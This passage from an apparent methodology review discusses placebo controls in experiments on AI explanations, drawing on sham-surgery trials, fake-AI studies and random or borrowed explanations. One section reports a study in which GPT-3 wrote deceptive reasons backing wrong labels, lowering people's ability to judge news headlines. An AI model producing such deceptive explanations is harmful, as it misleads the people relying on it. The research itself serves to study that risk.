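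The same kind of survey can also support an active comparison. Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, asked people how much a walking programme or a stretching programme would improve performance on three mental tests. Expectations did not differ significantly and, if anything, favoured stretching, the usual control. This makes it less likely that expectations explain why walkers improve more in trials. But the researchers excluded 486 of their 657 recruits, mostly for incomplete answers, misunderstanding the task or already knowing about the research. People who exercise for six months may also come to expect more than people who read a paragraph about exercising.

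Researchers can test this more directly by changing people's expectations and seeing whether their performance changes. Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) told people in a video that an action game would improve attention. Among people who had already taken the attention test once, the video raised expectations but not scores. If this holds generally, unequal expectations will distort participants' ratings more than their accuracy.

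Unequal expectations also seem unlikely to explain the results of the matching experiment. Most people who saw the summarising program's sentences said the highlights were the most helpful information they had, and so did most people who saw the sentences closest in meaning. Yet the two groups' accuracy on hard questions differed by 22 points. People gave these opinions afterwards, so their expectations may have differed at the start, but expectations would need to have a very strong effect to produce a gap that large.

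The most practical way to guard against unequal expectations is to make the competing aids look alike, as in the Shapley audit, where analysts had no obvious reason to expect more from one bar chart than from another. This works only for explanations that can share a format. A confidence percentage and a heat map will always look different, so researchers who compare them need to check what people expect from each.

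## Whether expecting help changes performance or only opinion

If expecting help changes only how people rate an explanation, a researcher who measures accuracy has little reason to worry about it. If it also changes how well people do the task, it could account for part of any gain over a control group that gets no explanation. Recent heart trials show how much ratings and objective measurements can differ, and experiments with fake AI systems test whether the expectation alone improves performance.

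### Ablation for atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often causes palpitations, breathlessness and fatigue. In catheter ablation, a doctor passes a thin tube through a vein to the heart and destroys small areas of tissue to block the faulty electrical signals. Doctors do this more than 500,000 times a year, according to idw's *Treating atrial fibrillation* (2026). Patients usually feel much better afterwards, but in nearly all the early studies they knew which treatment they had received.

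Three trials have compared ablation with a sham procedure. Beimel, Uhe and colleagues (2026) review all three in *Pulmonary Vein Isolation in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, and some of them also ran the largest, PVI-SHAM-AF. Doctors sedated the sham patients and put tubes into a vein in the groin, but did not cross into the left side of the heart or destroy any tissue. If a patient's heart was out of rhythm during either procedure, doctors could reset it with an electric shock (cardioversion).

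The table gives results after six months. Quality of life comes from a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Trial | Patients | Arrhythmia, ablation against sham | Quality of life, ablation minus sham | Sham patients who had cardioversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAM-PVI | 126 | Time in arrhythmia down 60.3% against 35.0% | 18.4 points | 77% |
| PFA-SHAM | 60 | No recurrence in 93.3% against 16.7% | 32.6 points | 13% |
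| PVI-SHAM-AF | 262 | Arrhythmia on a week-long recording in 21% against 41% | 2.6 points | 36% |

Ablation reduced the arrhythmia in every trial. It also clearly improved quality of life in SHAM-PVI, with a confidence interval of 11.5 to 25.3 points for the difference (American College of Cardiology, *Pulmonary Vein Isolation Versus Sham Intervention in Symptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, 2024). In PVI-SHAM-AF, the quality-of-life score rose from 61.3 to 81.1 with ablation, but also from 59.2 to 74.9 with the sham, and the confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0. Estimates of the smallest difference that matters to patients range from 5 to 19 points, so PVI-SHAM-AF ruled out a large average benefit but perhaps not a small one.

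Cardioversion is a real treatment, so it may have contributed to the sham group's improvement. A placebo explanation that accidentally included useful information could likewise improve performance. But cardioversion does not explain why the trials disagree, since sham patients in SHAM-PVI were twice as likely to have it as those in PVI-SHAM-AF, yet ablation still beat the sham by 18 points. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, may also have contributed, since about 90% of patients in PVI-SHAM-AF took them during follow-up, compared with only about 40% in SHAM-PVI. Beimel and colleagues doubt that these drugs improve quality of life enough to account for the whole sham response.

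The trials also enrolled different patients. PFA-SHAM took only people with a quality-of-life score below 50, who had more room to improve. Among PVI-SHAM-AF patients who scored below 50, however, scores rose by 35.9 points with ablation and 30.8 with the sham. The sham group in PFA-SHAM gained only 11.3.

The remaining explanations are expectation, extra medical attention and natural fluctuation in the disease. None of the trials had an untreated group, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The real effect of ablation may also have differed between trials, since it prevented far more recurrences in PFA-SHAM than in PVI-SHAM-AF, although the two trials measured recurrence differently.

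The heart recordings supported the same conclusion in all three trials, while the questionnaire results conflicted, which seems to favour objective outcomes. But factors other than ablation affected the recordings as well. Time in arrhythmia fell by 35% in the SHAM-PVI sham group, so a study without a control group would have exaggerated the effect of ablation on the rhythm too.

People may raise their forward simulation score by reading more carefully if they think it will help, whereas patients cannot steady their heartbeat on a recording by concentrating. To find out whether belief affects test scores, researchers have to test people on tasks.

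### Word puzzles with a fake AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, though it was not. Participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each word.

The first experiment randomly assigned people to three groups, with 255 left after exclusions. Everyone read about all three versions of the system before learning which one they had.

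| What people were told | People | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 84 | 70.6% |
| The system responds to your errors | 93 | 71.1% |
| An AI reads your stress through the webcam | 78 | 67.6% |

Compared with people who were told of no adjustment, those in the error group expected to do better and thought afterwards that they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Neither story significantly changed the number of puzzles people solved, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points on each comparison. The difference in expectations may partly reflect disappointment in the control group, who knew that others were supposedly getting help.

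In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half of the original 100 recruits started with the AI and half without, so practice should not have favoured either condition. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, or about 24 puzzles in each condition. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as higher with the AI.

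This is good evidence that a description can change opinions without changing performance nearly as much as people expect. It does not rule out some effect on performance, because the second experiment's margin of error is, by a rough calculation, about 6 percentage points. That is as large as the presence effect in the invented example of 60%, 66% and 68%.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI tended to improve more when they used it (a correlation of 0.28), and suggested that strong enough expectations might improve performance. But the order of the conditions could produce the same correlation. People who had the AI second had already practised, so they had reason to expect a better score and were likely to get one. Starting half the participants in each condition removes the effect of practice from the average difference, but not from this correlation.

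Similar correlations in other fields are also hard to interpret. In *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning*, some people in the sham groups said they felt a current that was not there, and they learned about as fast as the best performers. Their belief in the stimulation may have helped them learn faster, or they may have been more alert from the start.

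### Letters on a screen

The best-known evidence that belief improves performance comes from Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They told participants that an AI was adapting the pace of the task to their stress, which it measured through electrodes on their fingers. Of the 64 people in the final sample, 31 read that the AI improved performance and 33 read that it made performance worse.

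Each person did 200 trials with the fake AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive". The researchers varied the order. They excluded six people from the performance analysis, mostly for very low accuracy or too many missed responses.

| | Response time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fake AI active | 604 ms | 90.07% |
| Fake AI inactive | 611 ms | 89.35% |
| First half of the experiment | 619 ms | 89.29% |
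| Second half of the experiment | 596 ms | 90.13% |

People were slightly faster and more accurate when they thought the AI was on, whichever description they had read. Practice had a much larger effect on speed (23 ms) than believing the AI was on (7 ms). But practice probably does not explain the AI result, because about the same number of people started with each condition. Even if all six excluded people had started with the same condition, the imbalance would account for only about 2 ms. The researchers also adjusted for order.

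A more serious problem is that the effect could be due to chance. The reported effect size implies that the difference between conditions varied from person to person with a standard deviation of nearly 60 ms, so the 7 ms average across 58 people has a margin of error of about 15 ms either way. The published analysis showed a much clearer effect, but it apparently assumed that the fake AI affected everyone equally and based its precision on more than 22,000 individual responses. Unlike the AI effect, the practice effect is large enough to stand out even when variation between people is taken into account.

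The researchers also fitted a model of decision-making in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. The results suggested that people gathered evidence faster with the fake AI. This is a possible account of how belief might affect performance, but the model was fitted to the same responses, so it does not provide independent support.

Ten of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 had some doubts. The gain did not depend on how much they believed. Kloft and colleagues treat this as a sign that the effect is robust, but if belief caused the gain, participants who believed more should have gained more.

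Belief had a larger effect on people's estimates of their own scores than on the scores themselves. On average, before and after the task, they credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers out of 200, while the real difference was one or two.

The negative description did not stop people from expecting help. In an online check, another 90 people read only the negative description and rated their expectations without doing the task. Those who had to pass a comprehension test before continuing were less optimistic than the others and did not expect the AI to increase their number of correct answers. Some of the optimism in the laboratory may therefore have come from people who had not read the description carefully.

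Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* presents the laboratory result too confidently. Robin Welsch, who co-led the study, concludes there that many studies may have been "skewed in favor of AI systems". He may well be right about studies that rely on ratings, but for objective performance, this experiment supports at most a gain of about 1%.

### Attempts to find the effect again

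More recent experiments have mostly found that positive expectations do not improve performance. For *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning gave 28 students an ordinary mouse and asked them to click on targets of different sizes. For one of the three sets of trials, they said that AI was smoothing the cursor's movement, and for another that AI was adjusting it using a sensor under the other hand. They also staged a minor setup error to make the story more believable. Every student did all three sets, in one of six random orders.

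| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Usability rating (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by two points on a seven-point scale, but performance hardly changed. A rough calculation from the reported statistics rules out an improvement of more than about 4% in the combined score. It does not rule out the 1% gain in speed that Kloft and colleagues reported, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

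The usability and workload ratings did not improve either, although students in interviews called the "predictive" mouse "smoother" and "faster". Belief can therefore influence what people say in interviews without improving their ratings on a standard questionnaire. The mouse may have been too familiar for a label to change how people rated it.

*Beyond expectations* (2026) reports an online experiment in which older adults did a test of perception and attention. People given a positive suggestion expected to improve and thought they had, but performed no better than the control group. A negative suggestion did affect performance. Gonçalves and colleagues' video about action games had also raised expectations without raising scores.

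Given the effect of negative suggestion, disappointment in a no-explanation group may affect even objective outcomes. A researcher can reduce this risk without a placebo by not mentioning explanations to people who will not see them.

### Belief and reliance on advice

These experiments tested belief in assistance, not in explanations. In an explanation study, both groups usually see real model output, so the group without explanations may already expect help. Adding an explanation could therefore raise expectations much less than switching on a supposed AI does.

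The fake AI in these experiments never suggested which word or letter to choose, so participants had no advice to accept or reject. When people do see a model's answers, however, expecting an explanation to help can change their accuracy by making them trust those answers more. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of the model's answers, whether or not they are right, without improving anyone's understanding. If the model is right 90% of the time, people gain 4.5 points of accuracy from the right answers and lose 0.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 4 points. If the model is right half the time, the net gain is zero.

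Some evidence suggests that belief in technology changes people's choices. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people with high expectations of a sham technology made riskier decisions. Empty explanations also seem to have increased acceptance of recommendations in the nutrition and mathematics studies. Belief can still affect an objective outcome, but scoring participants separately on cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong makes the effect visible.

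Experiments with placebo explanations test the question more directly, but their results are mixed. Random highlights improved accuracy in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, but placebos did not improve test results in the chess and Social Security experiments. A placebo gives participants both an expectation of help and something to read, so even a clear result would not show which of the two caused it.

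### The balanced placebo design

Researchers can separate the effect of receiving help from the effect of expecting it with the balanced placebo design, which varies what people receive independently of what they are told. This design has been used in experiments with painkillers and antihistamines.

Presenting a real explanation as filler text would remove the expectation of help, but it would also remove people's reason to use the content, and they might skip it.

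A better version would tell all participants that the text describes the model and vary only what they hear about the text's usefulness. Half might read that such explanations had greatly improved people's scores in earlier tests, and the other half that the explanations had made no difference. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Told that the explanations help | Told that they make no difference |
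|---|---|---|
| Real explanation | 68% | 65% |
| Placebo explanation | 66% | 61% |

- The content effect is 68 − 66 = 2 points among people who expect help, and 65 − 61 = 4 points among people who do not.
- The expectation effect is 68 − 65 = 3 points with the real explanation, and 66 − 61 = 5 points with the placebo.
- The interaction is 2 − 4 = −2 points, which means that content and belief together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

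An ordinary placebo-controlled study has only the left-hand column, so it would find a content effect of 2 points but would not show that the same content raises scores twice as much for people with low expectations. Adding a group with no explanation, which scores 60% in this example, would also split the presence effect into two parts. Of the placebo's 6-point advantage over no explanation, 5 points would come from the promise of help and 1 from having something to read.

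The fake-AI experiments resemble the bottom row of this table. Their participants never received working assistance, so the results cannot show whether belief makes real help more or less effective. Von Felten and colleagues left out a working AI because each student used every version of the mouse, and real help in one set of trials could have affected the next. Assigning each person to only one group would avoid that problem but require many more people.

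Interactions require especially large samples to measure. If scores varied as much as in the first word-puzzle experiment, a study with 200 people in each of the four groups would have a margin of error of about 2 points on the average effects of content and expectation. The margin on the interaction would be about 4 points, twice the size of the interaction in the example.

The design also depends on participants believing what they are told. As the online test by Kloft and colleagues suggests, researchers should check that participants have understood the description and then ask how much help they expect. If both halves expect the same help, researchers can't tell from equal scores whether belief affects performance. At least some of the descriptions will be false, so researchers also need to tell participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

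### A result that would settle the question

To show that expectation does not matter for forward simulation, a study would need to clearly change people's expectations and still find nearly equal accuracy in both columns, for both real and placebo explanations. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as nearly equal, such as a confidence interval for the difference that stays within 2 points of zero. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because its margin of error could be wide, as in the word-puzzle experiments.

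Even then, a placebo group might be useful for measuring the effects of reading and time on task. It would be unnecessary for that purpose only if people who read a placebo also did as well as people who saw no explanation, within the same narrow margin.

If promising help raised accuracy with both real and placebo explanations, researchers would need a placebo group to support any claim about the effect of an explanation's content, even with an objective outcome. If the promise raised accuracy only with real explanations, the likely reason would be that people read more closely when they expected to learn something. A placebo group would not reveal this effect, because the promise would not help people whose explanations contained no useful information. Researchers would have to vary whether participants were promised help.

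A single experiment could answer the question only for tasks similar to the one it uses. Belief may matter little when people click on targets as fast as they can and much more when they have to work through a long explanation. A sensible first experiment would use a task where careful reading improves performance, because an expectation effect should be easiest to find there.

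## Whether an explanation can be made inert

A placebo group can isolate the effect of an explanation's content only if the placebo lacks that content and does no harm of its own. Surgeons have developed such controls for operations, and much of their method also applies to explanations.

### Leaving out one step

ASPIRE, the main guidance on sham operations, came out of an expert workshop in Oxford and appeared in *The Lancet* in 2020. The same project produced DITTO, a framework for designing the sham. *Further considerations for placebo controls in surgical trials* (Campbell, Beard and colleagues, 2023) updated the guidance after a second workshop. The basic method is to break the operation into parts, identify the part believed to produce the benefit, omit it and keep the rest.

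Keeping the rest of the procedure can require staff to act, as it did in the FIDELITY trial. DITTO recommends that staff match the time spent in the operating theatre and talk as though they were doing the full procedure. They may also splash saline so that the patient hears it, or move an endoscope about.

Campbell and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely a sham imitates the real treatment. Higher fidelity usually means more risk for the patient, so they ask how much fidelity the research question needs and whether the risk is proportionate. If the risk is too high, the trial should not go ahead. They also consider it unethical to reduce the risk by making the sham too crude to answer the question.

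*Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues, 2023) gives similar advice for physical, psychological and educational treatments. Its guideline, the CoPPS Statement, excludes surgery because surgeons have options that therapists lack, such as anaesthesia. According to its checklist, researchers should define the mechanism they are studying and list the components thought to act through it. They should then design a control that copies as many of the other components as possible, and pilot it before the trial.

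The checklist also requires the control to be inert "for the studied mechanism", which is easier to achieve than making it inert in every respect. For example, a physiotherapist testing a sudden thrust to the spine could use a control with the same touch and conversation but no thrust. This control may well relax patients, but it still allows a fair test of the thrust.

Applied to a saliency map, the recipe looks like this.

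| Part of the saliency map | In the control |
|---|---|
| Instructions that introduce the map as an explanation | Keep |
| Colours, layout and time on the screen | Keep |
| Size and smoothness of the highlighted areas | Keep |
| Help in finding the important object in the picture | Depends on the claim |
| Link between the highlighted areas and the model's output | Remove |

The fourth row is difficult because the right control depends on the researcher's claim. A map that draws attention to a bird hidden in leaves is useful even if it has nothing to do with the model. If the claim is that maps help people identify birds, that help is part of the benefit, and the control should not provide it. If the claim is that maps help people understand the model, the control group should get the same help so that it cancels out.

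### Where the analogy with surgery strains

An explanation helps only if people read it, understand it and take it seriously. In this respect it resembles psychotherapy more than surgery, since trimming cartilage changes a knee whether or not the patient believes in the operation. If a therapist persuades a patient that panic attacks pass, the patient's new confidence is both an expectation and the intended result of the therapy. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues note that controls for psychological therapies often do not resemble the therapy, and that some researchers avoid such trials.

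An explanation's content also creates some of the expectation. People who read a reason that makes sense may trust the next one more and study it more closely. A placebo that makes less sense therefore reduces this trust and attention as well as removing the information, and no rewording can fully separate these effects.

Participants can also inspect a sham explanation and see that it is wrong, for example when the heat map for "dog" covers the sky. Patients given sham surgery under anaesthetic cannot see whether the surgeon trimmed the cartilage.

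The biggest difference from sham surgery is that a researcher often can't remove the active part of an explanation. A surgeon can stop before the cut and leave the knee unchanged. A heat map must highlight something, and people will take the highlighting as a fact about the model, usually a false one. A sentence can avoid falsehood by being vague, but readers may then notice that it is empty. Sham operations can also include an active treatment, as when sham patients in the heart trials had cardioversion, but they rarely do the opposite of the real operation.

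A placebo explanation that looks real enough to convince people may contain enough real information to help them. The problem is different in sham surgery, where a closer imitation puts the patient at more risk.

### Random weights

The simplest way to remove the information from a feature attribution is to replace its weights with random numbers. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, which reports an experiment with 796 online workers. Participants saw bar charts explaining two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

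Each participant made ten choices with one type of chart. Some charts showed SHAP values, and others showed the weights of two simple regression models, ridge and lasso. The random charts looked the same, but their bars were unrelated to either model. Half the groups saw models with 19 numeric features, and the other half saw "sparse" data with eight more features, most of them categorical.

| Correct choices | Random bars | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
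|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| With sparse data | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

Overall, random charts did about as well as lasso and better than ridge, and SHAP beat random charts by 6.8 points. On the sparse data, SHAP beat guessing by 19.5 points, but random charts also beat guessing by 10.2 points, so comparing SHAP only with guessing would have credited it with too large a gain.

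Surprisingly, people shown random bars did better than guessing. The screen also displayed each model's error, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the lower error, although the instructions told them not to just do that. This rule gives the right answer to five of the ten questions with 19 features and six of the ten with sparse data, very close to the scores of 49.5% and 60.2%.

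The researchers call this speculation and say it needs a proper test. If everyone who ignored the displayed error was guessing, nearly all participants would have had to follow the rule to reach 60%. Less rule-following would have been enough if participants followed the rule mainly on the questions where it happened to work.

If the suggestion is right, the weights were inert but the rest of the screen still affected people's choices. A group that saw the errors without any bars would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one. Without that group, it also can't show whether random bars made people do worse than they would have with no bars. The task was also limited to choosing the better model, which people might do well without being able to predict either model's output.

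Random weights can also look absurd. Most people would be suspicious of a chart in which the number of reviews mattered far more to the price than the number of bedrooms. The bars may also have unusual lengths, such as one very long bar where real charts have several medium ones. A researcher can keep the bar lengths realistic by shuffling the real weights among the features.

Shuffling the weights can also leave part of the explanation intact. With *n* features, each has a 1/*n* chance of getting its own weight back, so on average *n* × 1/*n* = 1 feature keeps the right weight, however long the list is. In a list of five features, that is a fifth of the explanation. The researcher can discard any shuffle that returns a feature's own weight, but swapping two nearly equal weights still changes very little.

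### Maps made without the model

A random heat map looks even stranger than a random bar chart, because real maps tend to form smooth patches over recognisable things. For a more natural control, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a program that marked the eye-catching areas of each picture without using the model.

The study recruited 1,150 online workers and used three sets of images. Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. While studying, some saw a heat map from one of six explanation methods, some saw the control map and some saw no map. Nobody saw a map during the tests, so a map could not give away the answer. Each group had about 30 people.

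The table averages the three tests. The last column gives the best of the six methods for each set, which makes the real explanations look slightly better than they were.

| Images | No map | Control map | Best real map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Two species of fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Colin and colleagues included the control in case seeing any map at all made people more engaged. Engagement clearly does not explain the result for huskies and wolves, where the best method beat having no map by 21 points and the control map by 24.

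They also concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. The control group did slightly worse on two sets of images and slightly better on the third, and with so few people the margin of error on each difference is at least 5 points.

The control map may still have misled people about the huskies. The researchers had deliberately used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. A map of eye-catching areas would often mark the animal instead, suggesting the wrong rule, though it would have suggested the right one if the model had relied on the animal's face. A map made without the model can therefore help, mislead or do nothing, depending on how closely the areas the model relies on match those that catch the eye. Researchers can check this before recruiting anyone by measuring how much the control maps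 overlap with the real ones.

None of the six methods helped with the foxes, so even the real explanations were close to inert on this task. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the ears are highlighted on both foxes, people still don't know which shape of ear the model associates with which fox.

### An explanation from another case

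A researcher can also show people a real explanation of a different output. It has the right length, vocabulary and style, because the same method produced it. Lukassen and colleagues built their placebo this way, though they tested it on language models rather than people.

In one study, a forecasting model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of the forecasts for readers without technical training. The same models then estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges of error. They did this with no written explanation, with the one written for that week, or with one from another week, which the researchers assigned by shuffling.

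The judges chose the correct range 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers emphasise the result for confidence, which was measured on a five-point scale.

| Judge | No explanation | Another week's explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
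| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| Both | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The placebo produced about two thirds of the average increase, which favors this conclusion. But the placebo's advantage over no explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), while the real explanation's advantage was clear (p = 0.0015). The difference between real and placebo explanations was not significant either, but the estimate was imprecise. Real explanations raised confidence by 1.10 on the scale of the statistical model, and the confidence interval for the part due to content runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so content could account for anywhere from none of the increase to most of it.

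The two judges also behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1 became much more confident with the right explanation than with the wrong one, which suggests that content mattered. GPT-4o was no more confident with the right explanation than with none. Neither pattern fits the conclusion the researchers drew from the average.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the judges did the same task, and adding the right explanation to the same background figures did not significantly raise their confidence. These results therefore do not establish that the presence of text raises confidence, but it is a reasonable hypothesis to test on people.

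A borrowed explanation still contains information about the model. The example in the paper includes the forecasting model's typical error and describes how the model uses recent consumption and the time of year, and these general facts hold for every week. The judges already had the error figures in all three conditions, so this information probably made little difference to them, but it could help people who had no other information about the model.

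An explanation borrowed from another case may also be easy to spot. The same example begins by explaining why the prediction is 175.44, which would look strange beside a forecast of 210. The judges also had the correct SHAP values for the week they were considering, so they could have noticed the mismatch. Researchers can make the mismatch less obvious by borrowing from a similar case with the same output, but then more of the explanation will be true of the new case. If a model labels two photographs "dog" because of floppy ears, a good explanation for one is also good for the other.

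A placebo would have been more useful in another of their experiments, which had none. The researchers fed the forecasting model implausible past consumption, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm ones, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30.0% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15.0% when they saw one. The explanations may have reassured them by describing strange inputs as though they were normal, or simply by being fluent. A borrowed explanation could have helped distinguish these possibilities.

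### Maps from a scrambled model

For images, another option is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the real explanation method on the randomized model. Participants see the resulting heat map beside the original model's output. This control keeps the method's typical texture but removes whatever the model had learned in training.

The idea comes from a test of explanation methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models in 2018 to see whether their saliency maps would change. They also trained models on randomly assigned labels, so there was nothing real to learn. Only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced maps that looked much the same whether or not the model worked. Given a picture of a handwritten zero, several methods still produced a sensible-looking zero for a model that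 did no better than chance.

If a method fails this check on the images in a study, the scrambled map is useless as a placebo. The real and control groups would see almost the same pictures, so they would perform equally well even if the maps helped both, for example by showing where the digit is. A tie would show only that the maps were alike, which the researcher could have learned by comparing them on a computer.

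Even if a map changes little, the method may not always ignore the model. Chaszczewicz cites later work showing that the result depends on the combination of method and task, because a network's structure can produce plausible maps even with random weights. In some of the original tests, maps that looked alike also differed on numerical measures. Appearance matters more in a study with human participants, so a researcher should first ask a few people to tell the real maps from the scrambled ones. If they can't, the study needs a different control. If they can easily, because the scrambled maps look like static, participants may guess which kind they have.

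### Tautologies

Unlike all the controls so far, a tautology can't give people false information about the model, because it only repeats what they already know. The nutrition app's "because the algorithm takes them into account" and the chess assistant's description of a move as "most advantageous" are nearly tautologies.

A tautology is hard to make as long as a real explanation. One sentence takes a few seconds to read, while a list of reasons may take half a minute, so the two differ in reading time as well as content. A whole paragraph of tautologies would match the length, but few people would read it to the end. A true but general description is often a better filler. For an image classifier, researchers might tell participants that the model compares each picture with patterns it found in thousands of labelled examples. This gives participants a little information, but it doesn't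 help them predict which label a particular picture will get.

Heat maps have no natural inert version. An evenly coloured map may not be neutral, because people could reasonably take it to mean that every part of the picture mattered equally, which is rarely true.

### When the control misleads people

If a placebo makes people perform worse than they would with no explanation, comparing the real explanation with it makes the real one look more helpful than it is. For example, if people score 60% with no explanation, 60% with the real one and 52% with the placebo, the real explanation appears to add 8 points even though it did not improve scores over having no explanation.

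In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog", with 95% or 70% of the labels correct. One group saw no explanations, another saw boxes around distinctive features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around the background or patches of plain fur. The students then predicted whether the system would correctly label each of 50 new photographs.

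Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than students who had seen meaningful boxes or none. The latter two groups expected about the same number. If the study had compared only the two kinds of boxes, meaningful explanations would have seemed to increase people's faith in the system. The comparison with students who had seen no boxes shows that the meaningless ones reduced it.

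The supposedly meaningless boxes gave students information about the system. A system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them is likely to fail on a dog indoors, so students who believed the boxes had good reason to expect mistakes. The experiment shows that an arbitrary explanation can be informative in an unhelpful way. It does not show how such boxes would affect people's understanding of a real model, because Nourani and colleagues drew the boxes by hand and measured how accurate people thought the system was.

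Deliberately false explanations can do more damage. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect labels, and the reasons always supported the label. The last column shows how well people told true headlines from false ones.

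| What people saw | Rating of true headlines | Rating of false headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Correct label with honest reasons | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label with deceptive reasons | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

Honest reasons improved people's ability to tell the headlines apart by 0.22 points compared with a correct label alone. If the deceptive reasons had been the only control, the improvement would have appeared to be 2.44 points, 11 times as large. Of the 2.22-point difference, 1.72 points come from the wrong labels and 0.50 from the harm that deceptive reasons did on top of them.

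A careful researcher would not use a wrong label with a deceptive argument as a placebo, but a shuffled or borrowed explanation can accidentally create a milder version of the problem if it happens to support a plausible but false account of the model. The effect also depends on the material, since adding reasons to the labels made no significant difference in a parallel experiment with trivia statements.

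Danry and colleagues also checked whether each reason logically supported its label. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less on average if the reason did not support the label. For true headlines that the AI called false, the logic made no significant difference. People therefore noticed bad reasoning at least some of the time, so a researcher who fills a placebo with illogical reasons can't assume it will be as convincing as a real explanation.

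A no-explanation group is the most direct protection against a misleading control. If the placebo group does clearly worse than people who saw no explanation, the researcher should not describe the gap between real and placebo explanations as a benefit of the real ones. The placebo could do harm through false content or through the time and attention that any text takes up. A tautology of similar length would help to tell these apart, because it takes up time without giving people a false idea of the model.

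Campbell and colleagues also favour an untreated group when surgeons doubt an established operation, because without one it is unclear how to interpret equal results from the operation and the sham, as the CSAW trial showed. They accept two groups when the only question is whether the operation beats its sham, partly because a third group adds cost, though an extra group costs little in an online study.

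### Matching the control to the claim

No control explanation is inert for every purpose, so researchers have to choose one based on what they want to claim. The control should differ from the real explanation only in the information they claim is responsible for the effect.

| Claim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| People benefit from knowing which features mattered to the model | The same weights, moved to other features |
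| A heat map shows people what this model learned, beyond what stands out in the picture | A map made from the picture alone, or from a scrambled model |
| An explanation helps people with this case, beyond general facts about the model | An explanation of another case with the same output |
| People accept a recommendation because of the reasons given | A tautology or a general description of similar length |

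Suppose a hospital's model detects pneumonia in X-rays, and its developers claim that heat maps help doctors predict when it will fail. A tautology would be too weak a control, because a heat map also draws attention to cloudy areas of the lung, which could help doctors whatever the model does. A map of cloudy areas made without the model would give the control group the same help. If the model relies on a marker in the corner of the image, only the real map would reveal it.

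The researcher should then test whether the control leaks information about the model's output. One way is to train a program to predict that output with and without the control, adapting a screening method that Chen and Talwalkar proposed for real explanations. If the control improves the program's predictions on new cases, it contains information that people might use too. A short pilot can show whether people find the control believable and whether it makes them do worse than people who see no explanation.

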